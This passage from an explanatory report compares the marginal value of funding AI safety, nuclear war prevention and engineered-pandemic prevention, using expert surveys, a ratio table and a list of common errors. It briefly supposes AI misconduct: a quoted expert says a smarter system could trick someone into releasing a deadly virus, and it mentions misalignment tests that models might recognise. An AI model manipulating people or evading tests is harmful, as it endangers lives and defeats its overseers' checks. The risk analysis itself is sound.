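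Other groups are more divided. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, others called the evidence very weak, and others thought too little was known to give a number (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

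*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals' published estimates of AI risk, which range from less than 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Some are estimates of the chance of extinction, and others of a permanent loss of control. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the middle 90 percent of answers above zero ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

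The most useful recent forecasts for this calculation depend on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and a 2 percent chance if it were still only a capable assistant by then. Because the experts were forecasting deaths, these figures leave out futures in which people survive under the control of machines, but include disasters from which humanity would recover.

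#### What the spread does to the answer

The table shows the value of the next dollar spent on AI safety divided by the value of the next dollar spent on nuclear work, using the $30 million and $86 million budgets. A ratio below 1 favours nuclear work.

| AI risk (a) | n = 0.05% | n = 0.5% | n = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 37 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 77 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 230 | 23 | 5.7 |

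AI work comes out ahead in nine of the twelve cases. Favouring nuclear work requires a low estimate of the AI risk, a high estimate of the nuclear risk, or some of both. Uncertainty about n matters as much as uncertainty about a. The lowest value of n corresponds to an existential share of 1 percent, so better evidence about recovery from nuclear war could change the answer as much as better evidence about alignment.

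Someone unsure about *a* should use the mean of its possible values, not the median, because a proportional cut removes more risk in the cases where the risk is high. With Grace and colleagues' median of 5 percent, AI work is 3.7 times as good as nuclear work when *n* is 0.5 percent. With their mean of 16.2 percent, it is 13 times as good. Cotton-Barratt warns that a planner should average the value of each kind of work first and then divide, since averaging the ratios gives a misleading result.

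The model is least plausible at the extremes. If a is 99.9 percent and k is 0.1, the model implies that a 1 percent increase in spending would double the chance of survival, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. People who hold such estimates usually think that alignment research is failing and that more money would not change that. They would use a much lower k for research, and might prefer political work aimed at stopping development.

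The two risks must also cover the same years. Hubinger's estimate is for a decade. Over ten years, a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war and an existential share of 10 percent make n almost 1 percent, so AI work would be about 4 times as good instead of 7.7. Pairing a five-year nuclear risk with an AI risk for the whole century exaggerates the case for AI. Counting only the years to 2030 would understate it, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by then, even with rapid progress.

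### Counting only people now alive

Someone who cares only about people now alive should replace each existential risk with the expected share of those people it would kill. A 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills half of them gives 2.5 percent, compared with 0.5 percent when only existential catastrophes count. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the AI risk, a, stays at 10 percent.

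Nuclear work is now 2.3 times as good as AI work with the made-up budgets, but AI work is still 1.5 times as good as nuclear work with the researched ones. The moral view narrows the gap a great deal but does not reverse the answer by itself.

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. In the discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, readers quote a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that about half the people alive would die in expectation after a takeover. This would cut *a* to 5 percent and make nuclear work 1.4 times as good as AI safety work, even with the researched budgets. Someone who thinks living under machine control would be nearly as bad as death should use a figure closer to 10 percent.

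The yearly chance of war matters more than any of these factors. The median expert estimate in Williams and colleagues' nuclear survey implies a chance of about 0.24 percent a year, or 1.2 percent over five years. If such a war killed half of humanity and an AI catastrophe killed everyone, AI work would be about 6.5 times as good as nuclear work. Many wars that met the survey's threshold of 10 million deaths would kill far fewer than half of humanity. A present-minded funder who puts nuclear work first is therefore probably assuming that a race to AGI, or something equally serious, will make the coming years much more dangerous than the median estimate implies.

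Shulman and Thornley use a similar method to show how much such dangers matter to ordinary citizens. From Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

### Adding engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that someone has modified in a laboratory, adds a third factor. If its existential risk is b, the chance of coming through all three dangers is

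S = (1 − n)(1 − a)(1 − b).

Reducing b by one point is worth (1 − n)(1 − a) points, or about 0.9 with the original figures. Shulman and Thornley quote Ord's estimate of a 3 percent existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century. They also combine two Metaculus forecasts to get a 7.6 percent chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen reduces the world's population by at least 10 percent within a five-year period. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that one would cause extinction. As with nuclear war, most of the disasters in these forecasts would leave survivors who could rebuild.

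On Ord's figures for the century, the next dollar spent on preventing engineered pandemics would do more for humanity's survival than the next dollar spent on nuclear risk, as long as the pandemic field received less than about $930 million a year. It would do more than the next dollar spent on AI risk only if the pandemic field received less than about $24 million a year. Both thresholds assume that k is the same in all three fields. The calculation also uses an existential risk from nuclear war of 0.1 percent over the century, much lower than the 0.5 percent over five years used above.

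AI may be raising b. Scientists have used AI to help design new viruses, according to the L.A. Times, and Scripps News reported that a recent Anthropic report described researchers using Claude in work on viruses and toxins. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that a design would be enough. He compared the laboratory work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the model collapse.

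This evidence shows that AI can help trained scientists, but it does not measure how much AI helps someone who wants to cause a pandemic. The evidence is a reason to raise b somewhat above estimates made before 2022. A funder could also reasonably fund measures that would help against any pandemic. Shulman and Thornley mention better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, and safer laboratories.

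### Common errors

Some disasters could belong under more than one heading. For example, a forecaster asked about AI catastrophes might include a nuclear war that governments start over AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine because it was becoming so entangled with everything else. One respondent to the 59-person poll wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

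Suppose wars over AGI account for 0.3 of the 0.5 points in n, and the 10 percent estimate of a includes the same wars. The true chance of coming through both dangers is then 89.85 percent, not 89.55. Counting these wars twice changes the total only slightly, but it puts 60 percent of the nuclear risk under AI as well, where a planner might assume alignment research would reduce it. Better alignment would do little to stop a government from attacking a rival that was about to build an aligned superintelligence.

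A simple rule is to classify each disaster by the kind of work that would prevent it. Wars that people start, including wars over AI, belong in n. A war that a misaligned system starts deliberately belongs in a. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* follows this rule and leaves such wars out of its analysis because they would happen for quite different reasons. A pandemic that terrorists cause with AI's help belongs in b, and one that a misaligned AI causes belongs in a.

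Treating every nuclear war as extinction has a much larger effect. It raises n from 0.5 to 4.9 percent and, with the researched budgets, turns an AI advantage of 7.7 into a nuclear advantage of 1.3. Treating wars that humanity survives as harmless is the opposite mistake.

People also mistakenly use the average effect of past spending to estimate the effect of additional spending. Suppose each doubling of a field's spending removes one percentage point of risk. A field that grew from $62.5 million to $500 million doubled three times and removed three points, an average of about 0.7 points for each extra $100 million. The next doubling will cost another $500 million and remove one point, or 0.2 points per $100 million. A funder who relied on the average would expect more than three times the actual reduction in risk.

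A risk can therefore be large even when the case for spending more on it is modest. Respondents to the 59-person poll gave a median probability of 25 percent to extinction or disempowerment, yet leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover. They wanted much more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people. Those who expected AGI by 2032 favoured more spending on misalignment. One reader pointed out that the question was confusing, because some respondents may have wanted every field to grow while others were dividing a fixed sum.

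Even a correct ratio describes only typical projects. Cotton-Barratt notes that an unusually good project in one field is often better than a typical project in the other. If AI work is on average 7.7 times as effective as nuclear work, a nuclear project ten times as effective as a typical one should still be funded before a typical AI project.

### When to redo the calculation

Because the result is roughly proportional to each input, a funder can update it quickly when one of them changes. The following events would justify doing so:

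- **A large change in AGI forecasts.** Moving from a five-year transition to a ten-year one nearly doubles n if the yearly chance of war stays the same, and cuts AI's advantage from 7.7 to 4.
- **A crisis between nuclear powers.** A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, proof that submarines were easy to find, or a decision to automate nuclear launches could each roughly double n.
- **Better evidence on nuclear winter or recovery.** Lowering the existential share from 10 to 2 percent would make AI's advantage about five times as large.
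- **The arrival or departure of a major funder.** A new donor giving $17 million a year to nuclear work, as MacArthur once did, would lower the value of the next nuclear dollar by about a third.
- **AI agents that can do open-ended safety research reliably.** They would add to the resources for AI safety and reduce the value of paying people for the same work.
- **A better test for misalignment, or a serious failure that existing tests missed.** Either could change a, and a test that models cannot recognise might also make the next dollar of research more effective.
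- **A verified agreement to limit AI, or the collapse of one.** This could change both risks at once, as well as the number of years over which the nuclear risk accumulates.
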